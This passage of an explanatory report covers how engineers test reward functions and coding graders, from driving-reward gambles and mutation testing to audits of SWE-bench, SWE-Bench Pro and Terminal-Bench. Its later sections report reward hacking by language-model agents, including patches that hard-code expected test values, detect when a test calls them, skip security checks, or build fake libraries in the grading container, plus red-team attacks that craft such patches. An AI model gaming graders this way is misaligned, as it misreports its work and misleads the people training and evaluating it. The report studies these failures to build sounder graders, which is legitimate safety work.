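These are estimates. Knox and colleagues assumed near-perfect driving before the crash, and a route of one kilometre where a publication did not give the length. One of the nine rewards is for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But most of the gaps are so wide that other reasonable assumptions would not change the order, and a designer could have made the same calculation on paper.

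### From orderings to gambles

The reward of 1 point per metre and minus 100 for a collision is easy to repair. With a penalty of 300, the crash earns 150 − 300 = −150, and the order is correct. But an agent that sets off does not know whether it will arrive or crash. If it crashes halfway with probability q, its expected return is

(1 − q) · 300 + q · (−150) = 300 − 450q

which is above zero, the value of staying parked, whenever q is less than two thirds. The agent would rather drive than stay parked even if it crashed on six trips out of ten.

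The risk at which both choices are worth the same is the indifference point. Any penalty above 150 passes the ordering test, but at 151 the agent would still drive with a 99% risk of crashing. To find the penalty C for a chosen risk limit, the designer sets the expected return to zero:

C = 150 + 300 · (1 − q)/q

Limiting crashes to one in 100 trips requires a penalty of 29,850, and limiting them to one in 10,000 requires 2,999,850, about 10,000 times the penalty that made the ordering test pass.

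The ordering test therefore needs tests over gambles beside it. These use the same handwritten trajectories and weight their totals by probability.

```python
def gamble(risk):
    return (1 - risk) * total(arrive) + risk * total(crash)

assert gamble(1/20_000) > total(parked)   # safe enough to drive
assert gamble(1/5_000)  < total(parked)   # too risky to drive
```

Together, the two assertions accept penalties between about 1.5 and 6 million. The first rules out a penalty so large that even a very safe car would stay parked.

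Knox and colleagues expressed the indifference points of the nine driving rewards as kilometres per collision. Under the seven that failed the ordering check, even a certain crash is acceptable. The indifference point is one collision every 0.11 km for the reward for intersections with blocked views, and one every 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive's. (The paper prints −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash, which leaves out the car's speed, but its final result matches the −2,342 in the table.) The researchers also estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often would be acceptable.

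These results depend on how long the car stays parked. The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 points per step, which adds up to 1 point over 20 seconds of waiting and 3 points over the 60 seconds allowed in another version of the task. If the other two returns stay the same, the longer wait raises the tolerated collision rate from one every 0.11 km to one every 0.05 km. A test should therefore keep the car parked for the task's real time limit.

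The test should also use the discount factor from training. Knox and colleagues left discounting out, although nearly all the publications they reviewed used it. With a penalty of 300 and γ = 0.9, the trajectory that crashes after 15 seconds has a return of 79.4 − 68.6 = 10.8, so the reward that passed the ordering test now fails it. CIRL trained with γ = 0.9 and ten steps per second, so a collision three seconds away had about 4% of the weight of an immediate one.

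Gambles can also expose faults unrelated to safety. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. On the 300-metre route, a reward for progress gives both an average of 150 points. The researchers strongly prefer the service that cancels, so a test that expects this ranking fails until the designer also rewards arrival itself.

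A very large crash penalty can hinder learning because an untrained agent crashes often. A penalty of 3 million may teach it to stay parked before it has learned to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better initial policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as driving improves. The tests would then apply to the final weight, and the smaller weights would count as temporary shaping.

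People have to set the risk limit, using references such as accident statistics or monetary values. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 to its passenger, and death is the only harm considered, driving breaks even at one death per 580,000 trips. Knox and colleagues propose expressing the whole reward in money, so that terms with different units can be added without arbitrary weights.

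When the probabilities are written into the test, one calculation is enough. If they come from a simulator, the test has to run many times. *ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) presents a tool that calculates how many runs are needed. The tool runs the test 299 times to detect a violation that occurs in at least 1% of runs, with a 5% chance of missing it, and 2,995 times for one that occurs in at least 0.1%. Christensen and colleagues tried the tool on trained agents, including one that had to cross a frozen lake within 100 steps. That agent exceeded the limit in an estimated 0.2% of runs, and the tool found a violation in 99 of 100 attempts.

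However, the tool fails a program at the first violation. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the allowed 0.1%, would still fail the test about 78% of the time. An exact calculation over handwritten outcomes avoids these false alarms.

### Scoring partial agreement

An assertion only passes or fails, so a designer who is adjusting weights cannot see whether a change has brought the reward closer to the desired order. Muslimani and colleagues therefore turn the comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If a person and a reward function rank the same pairs, and there are no ties, the score is

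(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs they rank the same way and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and a longer formula handles ties.

In the driving example, arriving earns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 10% risk of crashing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than staying parked, though most people would rank it lower. The reward function therefore misorders one of the six pairs, and the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Safety requirements should remain assertions, because the score weights every pair equally and a mistake about crashes lowers it no more than one about comfort.

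Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 people with reinforcement-learning experience. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories from a small grid world and chose between pairs of reward functions. They chose the reward that produced the better agent 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings. But the "expert" ranking came from the same measure that was later used to evaluate the agents. A real expert's ranking could be less accurate, and the expert would need time to produce it, which Muslimani and colleagues did not count.

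In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing problem. All of them saw the returns of both trajectories in every pair, so they could check each ordering themselves. Six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. Apparently, it helped to have a program count the failed orderings.

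However, the groups were very small. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, that is only possible if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. If one more person had succeeded, the group's average would have doubled.

Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Much of this adjustment could be automated. If a reward is a weighted sum of modules, every test of an order or a gamble is a linear inequality in the weights. With w points per metre and a collision penalty of C, "crashing is worse than staying parked" becomes 150w − C < 0. A standard linear-programming solver can find weights that satisfy all such inequalities, or show that none exist. In a related approach, Muslimani and colleagues train a reward model to maximise a smooth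 version of their score. With either method, some rankings should be kept out of the fitting, because a reward fitted to its tests will pass them even if it is wrong elsewhere.

If no weights pass the tests, a module may be missing, or the reward may lack an input. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that no reward based only on the current situation can express certain orderings of trajectories. Suppose a robot paints two doors, and a person wants them to match. If the reward depends only on the current door and its colour, the totals for red-red and blue-blue have the same sum as the totals for red-blue and blue-red, because both sums contain the same four rewards, so the two matching results can't both score higher than the two mixed ones. The tests can pass once the state records the first door's colour.

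### Planting faults to judge the tests

A test suite may pass only because its tests are too weak to catch faults. Mutation testing measures how well a suite catches faults by planting them in copies of the code, called mutants. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose the driving reward now gives 1 point per metre, subtracts 3 million for each second of contact, and subtracts a small penalty for jolts. Its test suite contains the ordering test, the two gambles, and a test that one more second of contact lowers the total. The handwritten crash is head-on, and the car never jolts.

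| Planted fault | Ordering | Gambles | Longer contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the collision term reversed | fails | fails | fails |
| Penalty of 300 instead of 3 million | passes | fails | passes |
| Position in kilometres | passes | fails | passes |
| Only the first second of contact counts | passes | passes | fails |
| Only the front bumper counts | passes | passes | passes |
| Jolt penalty deleted | passes | passes | passes |

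The ordering test alone kills one of the six mutants, and the whole suite kills four. To catch the other two, the suite needs a trajectory that scrapes along the side of the van and a pair of trajectories that differ only in smoothness. Some surviving mutants are harmless. For example, doubling every weight doesn't change how the reward function ranks trajectories or gambles over them, so these tests cannot detect it and usually don't need to.

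Code coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, is a poor measure of test quality. One call to a four-line reward function executes every line. *Ockhamareto* (2026), which trains a language model to write unit tests, gives coverage no weight in its reward because an assertion that a result "is not None" runs the code without checking what it computes. 80% of the weight goes to the mutation score.

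In reinforcement learning, researchers have mainly used mutation testing on agents. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) presents a test harness for learning programs such as Q-learning and evaluates it with planted faults. The tests killed 90% of the mutants for 75% of the agents. Generic tests, which programmers can write once and apply to any problem modelled with the same library, killed almost half of all mutants. This is encouraging for relation tests, many of which would also be reusable across rewards, but the study did not evaluate tests of reward functions.

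Later work based its planted faults on real ones. *muPRL* (2024) analysed 2,787 posts about faults, derived 15 kinds of mutation and implemented eight. It also measures how well a set of tests exercises an agent. Mutation testing is harder for agents because training is random, so a mutant may do worse only by chance. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that the definition of "killed" can change which mutants count as caught. Most handwritten reward functions avoid the problem of randomness because they always return the same number for the same input.

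### Tests in place of a handwritten reward

Yu and colleagues propose Test-driven Reinforcement Learning, which replaces the handwritten reward with tests because designers may find tests easier to write. The designer writes two kinds of test, both of which examine a whole trajectory. A pass-fail test defines success, such as "the robot's torso stays above 1.2 metres". An indicative test returns a number, such as the torso's height, which guides the agent before it can pass the pass-fail test.

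The agent still learns from a reward, but a program derives it from the tests. The program repeatedly compares two trajectories by fixed rules:

1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they are equal.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass equally many, the program compares them on the test that past trajectories have passed least often, then on the next hardest.
4. If they are still equal, it compares the indicative results, starting with the measure that has improved least.

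A neural network learns to give the better trajectory the higher return, and a second network divides that return into rewards for individual steps. The agent trains on those rewards while the program keeps comparing new trajectories.

Yu and colleagues tried this on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, using two learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, and ten random seeds for each method. With SAC, their agents matched or outperformed those trained on the benchmark's handwritten reward, though they improved more slowly at first. With PPO, their agents did about as well on several tasks and clearly worse on others.

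In the most informative task, a two-legged robot must run with its body upright and its torso high. The handwritten reward gives height three times the weight of uprightness, yet the agent trained on it kept its body upright but its torso too low. The agent trained from tests met both posture requirements at about the same speed. However, its height, posture and speed fluctuated more, probably because the tests evaluate whole trajectories rather than single moments.

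This comparison favors the method in one respect, because the tests used only quantities from the benchmark's own reward, and its designers had already worked out that height, uprightness and speed were the right things to measure. The experiments therefore show that tests can replace the choice of weights, but not that they help a designer who doesn't yet know what to measure.

Some weighting remains because rule 2 counts every test equally. Suppose the simulated car has four tests: it arrives, it takes less than a minute, it drives smoothly and it touches nothing. A car that lightly scrapes past the stalled van fails only the last test, while a car that waits behind the van passes only the last two, so the program ranks the scraping car higher. Adding two more tests that only the scraping car fails, such as "damages nothing" and "stays half a metre from other vehicles", would put the waiting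 car ahead by four to three, so the number of tests acts as a weight. A safer rule would compare the cars on the collision test before counting the others.

### Trajectories nobody wrote

An engineer and a domain expert often choose and rank the trajectories together, but a self-driving car also affects passengers, pedestrians, residents and regulators, who may disagree with the ranking. Knox and colleagues avoided most disagreement by choosing cases with an obvious answer, such as a parked car and a certain crash. Such cases make reliable tests but find only gross faults. A passenger in a hurry and a parent living on the street might rank a fast, legal drive differently. A test for that case records a decision about whose preference counts, so the person responsible for the decision should sign off on it.

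The trajectories also need variety. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting qualitatively different behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200. This suggests that a small suite can be enough to compare rewards on familiar behaviour, but a larger sample from the same kinds of agents may miss the same unusual behaviour as the small one. They acknowledge that trajectories from one region may not reveal problems in another.

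An agent searches far more widely than any test author. If the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate at each of 30 steps, there are 3³⁰ possible action sequences, about 206 trillion. If one in a billion of these earns a high return for bad driving, there are about 200,000 such sequences, but 1,000 randomly chosen tests would have only a one-in-a-million chance of including one. Unlike random selection, the learning algorithm repeats whatever earned more than expected, so once exploration comes near one of these sequences, training moves towards it.

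Engineers can use the same kind of search to write tests. Before the main training run, they can use an optimiser that needs little compute to search the simulator for the highest-reward trajectory that breaks a written requirement, such as touching another vehicle, and the highest-reward trajectory that breaks none. If the one that breaks the requirement gets more reward, the pair is a new failing test. With the original penalty of 50, this search could find the scrape past the stalled van even if no one had thought to test for it. Unlike model checking, the search can miss a violation, but it needs only the simulator, not a finite model of the road.

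## How are the graders that reward language-model agents tested?

Engineers can also look for faults in the graders that reward language models for writing code. One way is to search for a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug.

Coding tasks often come from real repairs. SWE-bench, a widely used set of such tasks, pairs problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects with the code changes that resolved them, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model receives the problem description and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model can't see. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second group consists of regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix. A patch counts as correct only if every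 test passes.

SWE-bench is used to evaluate models, but training sets such as SWE-smith and R2E-Gym grade patches the same way. In training, the test suite is the reward code, so it needs tests of its own. Programmers usually write the suite's tests to check one particular change, and don't expect an optimiser to search for other patches that pass.

A grader can err by rewarding a wrong solution (a false acceptance) or by withholding the reward from a correct one (a false rejection). *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Engineers can't test a grader on every possible solution, but they can test it on a few whose correct grade is known.

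```python
assert grade(task, task.reference_solution) == 1

for stub in [empty_patch, empty_functions]:
    assert grade(task, stub) == 0

for wrong in task.known_wrong_solutions:
    assert grade(task, wrong) == 0
```

In coding tasks, the reference solution is the change the original programmers made, also called the gold patch. A stub policy is a trivial behaviour, such as submitting nothing. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails for all 642 tasks in their benchmark. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu and Xie (2026) checked that reference programs for their maths problems pass and faulty variants fail, which they call a "limited quality filter".

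Checking that a grader accepts the reference solution and rejects an empty patch doesn't show that it accepts other correct solutions. For example, one SWE-bench task is to add type hints to diagrams that a tool draws from Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. The reference solution passes because its author chose that name, and an empty patch fails because the function doesn't exist, but the grader also rejects every correct solution that uses another name.

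Weak tests can also go unnoticed. In a task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stored or returned anything passed. An empty patch would not expose this weakness because it is too easy to reject. A stub that defines the requested functions but leaves them empty is a better check.

### Constant answers and coin flips

In some tasks, even the simplest stubs earn high rewards. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in 147 environments and had to fix what they call constant-answer floors in 16 of them. A constant-answer floor is the score an agent can get by always giving the same answer, usually because most test cases have the same expected outcome.

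In one environment, agents had to write a graphics driver, which compiles small programs called shaders. In 93% of the visible compilation tests, the correct result was a failure to compile. A driver that rejected every shader would therefore score about 0.6, which is about 80% of each of the three best scores (0.71 to 0.76). The best driver that did not exploit this scored 0.37.

In another environment, the agent had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program got 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. In a chemistry environment, the agent had to name the ingredients of a reaction, and the grader compared the proposed molecules with the true ones. Because a product resembles its ingredients, submitting the product as the answer scored 0.67, more than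 the average for honest wrong answers.

A scoring formula can give no reward for constant answers but still reward guessing. In a cryptography environment, the agent's program had to accept valid test cases and reject invalid ones. For each group of cases, the grader multiplied the pass rate on the valid cases by the pass rate on the invalid ones. A program that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, because one of the two rates is 0. But a program that flips a coin for each case is right about half the time on both kinds, so it scores about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

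Zarov and colleagues simulated such a guesser and found that it would have scored about 12,200 points, eight times as much as a partly finished reference program. An agent in training would have received more reward for guessing than for making progress on the cryptography.

To fix this, they used Youden's J, which adds the two rates and subtracts 1. The table compares the formulas, and the rates for its last two programs are invented.

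| Program | Valid cases accepted | Invalid cases rejected | Product | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Works a little | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Works well | 95% | 90% | 0.86 | 0.85 |

If a program ignores its input and accepts each case with probability a, then on average it accepts a share a of the valid cases and rejects a share 1 − a of the invalid ones. Its J therefore averages a + (1 − a) − 1 = 0, whatever the value of a. The product of the two shares averages a(1 − a), which is largest when a = 1/2.

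This holds only if the grader keeps negative scores. Suppose a group has one valid and one invalid case. Guessing by coin flip gets both right a quarter of the time (J = 1), both wrong a quarter of the time (J = −1), and one right otherwise (J = 0). The average reward is 0, but if later code raises negative rewards to zero, it becomes 0.25, the same average as the product gives. With 50 cases of each kind, the clipped average is only about 0.04.

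Zarov and colleagues also scaled some scores so that a trivial baseline earns 0. For a prediction task, the score could be 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the error from always predicting the average. They then wrote permanent tests to check that every stub scores about zero, and they list four stubs: always pass, always fail, empty output and constant answer. The product formula would pass all four tests, so the list should also include a random guesser, with its score averaged over many runs.

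### One index for both errors

Youden's J can describe both an agent's program and a grader. For a grader, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) defines J as the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong solutions accepted. A grader that accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7.

Rad and colleagues study GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation σ. If rewards are 0 or 1, the average reward for a correct answer is the share of correct answers the grader accepts, and the average reward for a wrong answer is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference between these shares is J, so correct answers have an average advantage of J/σ over wrong ones. In the researchers' mathematical model of training, wrong answers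 die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and the language model learns nothing if J is zero. When they added artificial errors to the rewards for Python tasks, a small language model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative, as predicted.

A positive J is less reassuring when some kinds of wrong answer pass far more often than others. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct patches, 3% of honest mistakes, and every patch that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results. If this last kind makes up 2% of wrong patches, the grader accepts 4.9% of wrong patches overall, and J is still high at 0.85. But a patch that recognises the tests always earns 1 point, while a correct patch earns 0.9 on average. Training would then favour recognising the tests, and every additional false rejection would widen the gap.

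An average can also hide this kind of pattern in a real run. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on weak tests. Overall performance stayed within a preset margin of the comparison, although close to half of the reward given in error went to code with real bugs.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI looked for false rejections in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had already screened for unfair tests. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

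In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, as with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description left out. For example, one task came from a change that fixed three problems in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

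The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. Auditing only these tasks also made false acceptances hard to find. If a task's tests accept almost anything, o3 passes it every time and the task never enters the sample.

After this audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After agents investigated, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

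The agents and the engineers differed most about tests that were too weak. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests are probably harder to notice because they leave no failed attempt to investigate. A separate audit, reported in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This lower estimate is unsurprising, since a task with weak tests is broken but still solvable.

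### Repairing a benchmark

Dan and colleagues audited and repaired SWE-bench Pro. One audit used a language model to compare each instruction with the tests and the reference. The other ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task, then used a model to classify each failure as caused by the agent or by the task. Together they flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding which flags were justified, about two hours per flagged task.

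The engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. When the program couldn't read an application's name, the test required it to report "Sample", but agents following the instruction wrote programs that reported "Sample.app". The engineers repaired the instruction by telling agents to remove the ".app" ending.

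A second engineer checked each edited instruction by solving the task from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The edit stayed only if this solution passed the hidden tests. In effect, this gives the grader a second, independent reference solution. A check like this could have exposed the `get_annotation` problem, because a second programmer would probably have picked a different name.

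In total, the project repaired 391 tasks and retired 89. The table groups them by the defect that the main change addressed.

| Defect | Repaired | Retired | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 | rejects correct work |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | rejects correct work |
| Fault in the grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 | rejects correct work |
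| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | makes the task too easy |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | accepts incomplete work |
| Other | 15 | 6 | varies |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but that doesn't mean 66% of the grades were wrong. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to files that control grading, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of a project's entire suite. Some of these technical faults did affect results. Two models lost 44 runs because the old grader could not install its hidden tests if the agent had edited a supporting file that the installation also changed.

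The engineers could repair an unclear instruction by adding a sentence, but they generally did not write new tests, so they usually had to discard tasks with weak ones. Dan and colleagues argue that changing a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. The trade-off may be different for a training set, because discarding a task also removes what a model could have learned from it.

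The project also moved grading to a fresh container (an isolated software environment) that receives only the agent's patch. The original grader ran in the container the agent had just used, so an agent could earn the reward by altering the tools or libraries there instead of fixing the code. In a few runs, agents that could not download a library had made a fake one outside their patch, and their patches failed in the fresh container after passing in the original one.

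### Graders that stop working

A grader can be correct at release and fail later. Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents, went through human review, model-assisted review and attempts to exploit it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports faults in 28 of the tasks, some of which had more than one. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. In 43%, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a web page, and in 29% the limits on memory, time or other resources were too tight.

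Reading a task is a poor way to find out whether something it depends on has changed. Lower-cost models that audited the tasks agreed only weakly about which ones had this problem, with agreement scores of 0.21 to 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Buchanan and colleagues therefore rely on rerunning the reference solution. If a solution that used to pass now fails, the grader or its environment has broken. The same run measures how much time and memory a correct solution needs. Where a limit was too tight, they generally raised it to at least 1.5 times that amount.

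An engineer can run this check before every training run and drop any task whose reference no longer passes. Otherwise the model receives zero for correct work on those tasks, and the reward doesn't show that the task is at fault. The check requires a reference, and Zarov and colleagues found that 982 tasks in one public training set lacked the reference programs they needed.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

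The most detailed study of false acceptance is by Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. It covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and uses a language model as an attacker. The procedure has four steps:

1. The attacker sees the problem, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference. It proposes up to three patches meant to pass without solving the problem.
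2. The benchmark's own grader runs the patches.
3. A program compares each passing patch with the reference and discards copies.
4. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan runs it on the reference and on the patch, and compares the results.

A task counts as hackable if a passing patch gives a different result from the reference on any input. To avoid counting differences caused by randomness, Rajan runs the script twice on the reference and drops any input whose result changes.

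| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Difference on an input that the problem description states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. Across its three runs with the reference, Sonnet 5.5 found passing patches of this kind for 35 of the 49 tasks. An agent in training doesn't see the reference, so the last row is closest to its situation, although it makes far more than three attempts per task.

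Many of the patches worked only for the tests. Some returned the exact value a test expected, some handled only the names in a test, and one checked whether a test was calling it. Others were harder to judge, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a legitimate fix. When Rajan counted only tasks with a patch that a reader had labelled a hack, the rate for Sonnet 4 fell from 22.4% to 16.3%.

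The comparison with the reference also helps avoid counting a correct fix as a hack. An attacker told to cheat sometimes submits the real fix, because for a small bug the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the correct one. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 31% of its passing patches matched it. The first version of Rajan's paper lacked this check and reported that 28.6% of tasks were hackable. Three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable turned out to accept only the correct fix.

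The sample has only 49 tasks, from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even if the tasks had been chosen at random, a result of 22.4% would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 36%.

### Wrong fixes in training data

An attacker shows what a grader would accept, but not whether the grader has rewarded wrong work in practice. To find out, Rajan looked at trajectories from SWE-smith, which had released 5,016 that were used to train a coding model. SWE-smith kept each one because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as a reward, even though the model learned by imitating the trajectories rather than by reinforcement learning.

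Rajan took one patch per task from 12 projects, using only patches whose text differed from the reference, and obtained results for 873. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the problem description covered. A language model then reviewed this last group and classified 60 patches (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes and 91 as harmless, for example because they only returned results in a different order. It left 18 undecided.

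One of the wrong fixes made a login service skip its security checks. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 required components. A third recognised the random numbers in the tests and looked up the expected answers in a table.

Running the code can show that two patches behave differently on a given input, and anyone can repeat the run. Deciding whether the difference makes a patch wrong still takes judgement, and here only models, not people, judged the cases. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes the first model judged wrong and added 32 more, so the share judged wrong is 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. The reference patch can be wrong too, since in 15 of the cases judged harmless, the model's patch followed the problem description more closely than the reference did.

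The same procedure found a wrong-fix rate of 5.4% in trajectories from R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a sample from Open-SWE-Traces, a dataset NVIDIA released. The two rates are not directly comparable because the sampling and the review rules differed.

### Repairs need the same checks

Tests added to catch wrong patches can also reject correct ones. In Rajan's experiment, a language model wrote tests to catch wrong patches that pass the grader, and 61.9% of the tests with a clear result failed on the reference solution. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required a function to do the opposite of what its documentation describes. A grader that included such a test would reject the reference solution and probably every other correct patch. With GRPO, the model would then learn nothing from the task, because every attempt would earn zero.

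A repair test has to meet two conditions, and an engineer can check both by running it.

```python
assert run(new_test, reference_solution) == "pass"
assert run(new_test, wrong_patch)        == "fail"
```

Rajan compared this with asking a language model whether a test would block a wrong patch. Of the 61 "yes" answers that could be checked by running the code, 30 were wrong: 14 of the tests failed on the reference patch, and 16 passed on both the reference patch and the wrong one. In one version of the experiment, 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired according to the model, but running the tests confirmed only one.

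Running code can also give misleading results if the surrounding scripts hide their errors. One of Rajan's scripts applied the parts of a patch that fit, ignored the rest and ran the tests. Another read the patches from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of its 20 targets were the wrong text. Neither script reported a problem. Rajan recommends treating an error or a skipped test as a failed check.

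With these checks in place, repairs can work on a larger scale. A wider search of SWE-smith's trajectories raised the number of known wrong fixes to 324, and 290 of them now have a test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. Each test blocks a known wrong patch but may not block a slightly different one.

### What repaired graders still accept

Rajan also attacked SWE-Bench Pro V2 after its repair. In 23 of 100 sampled tasks, a patch passed the task's tests but failed an additional test that the reference patch passed. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to block unsafe arguments, but blocked only the two in the tests.

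This is consistent with the repair, because most of the defects Dan and colleagues fixed made graders reject correct work. One of their audits looked for changed behaviour that no test exercised, but the tests did exercise query rewriting, just with too few inputs. Their final check that an empty patch fails could not reveal this gap, and neither could a blind re-implementation, which tests the grader only on honest work.

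A simple program can also generate the wrong answers used to test a grader. In Terminal-Bench-Science, agents must produce scientific results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 of its tasks and damaged them in known ways, by scaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting values. This is mutation testing applied to the answer instead of the reward code. Thirty-five of the 40 graders rejected every clearly wrong output. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table whose most important entries were missing.

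The language-model attackers had not exploited any of these five graders. The attackers look for a shortcut that earns the reward, while damaged outputs reveal tolerances that are too loose and fields that the grader never reads. Damaged outputs are also easy to produce, and an engineer can run the grader on them again whenever it changes.

It is harder to measure how often models exploit weak tests without being asked to. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacker found 9 of 112 tasks hackable. Rajan's review of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the benchmark's public leaderboard confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. TestJack, a different auditing method that Rajan cites, refuted 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. The two audits examined different models and attempts, and Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it differed from the reference on a stated requirement and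 three model reviews all rejected it. Before those reviews, Rajan had found such a difference in 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%), so much of the gap may come from how each audit decides which differences matter.

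## What is watched in the reward while training runs?

Tests run before training cover only a small part of what the agent will try, so engineers keep checking the reward throughout the run. The simplest way is to plot a curve for each reward module, which takes little work in a framework like Isaac Lab that already sums each term separately.

### When the total hides a loss

Suppose the simulated car's reward has a progress module and a smoothness module, which gives reward for every step without a jolt. The table shows how much reward each module adds to an average episode, after weighting, at two points in training.

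| Module | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8 | 5 |
| Smoothness | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 14 |

A plot of the total reward shows a 40% increase. Separate curves for each component show that the car makes less progress than before, but the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss. Smoothness now makes up 64% of the reward, up from 20%.

The engineer can conclude that smoothness explains the whole rise, but cannot yet tell whether the agent is hacking the reward. The car may have raced through every bend before and now drive as its designer wanted, or the agent may have learned to avoid jolts by keeping the car parked.

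The smoothness reward can rise from 2 points to 9 without any change in the driving, for example if somebody raised the module's weight from 0.1 to 0.45. Episodes that last 4.5 times as long would have the same effect, because the module adds reward at every step, so the engineer should also plot each module's reward per step. Averages can also hide differences between drives. An average of 5 for progress could mean that every drive earns 5, or that five drives in eight still earn 8 and the other three earn nothing because the car never leaves.

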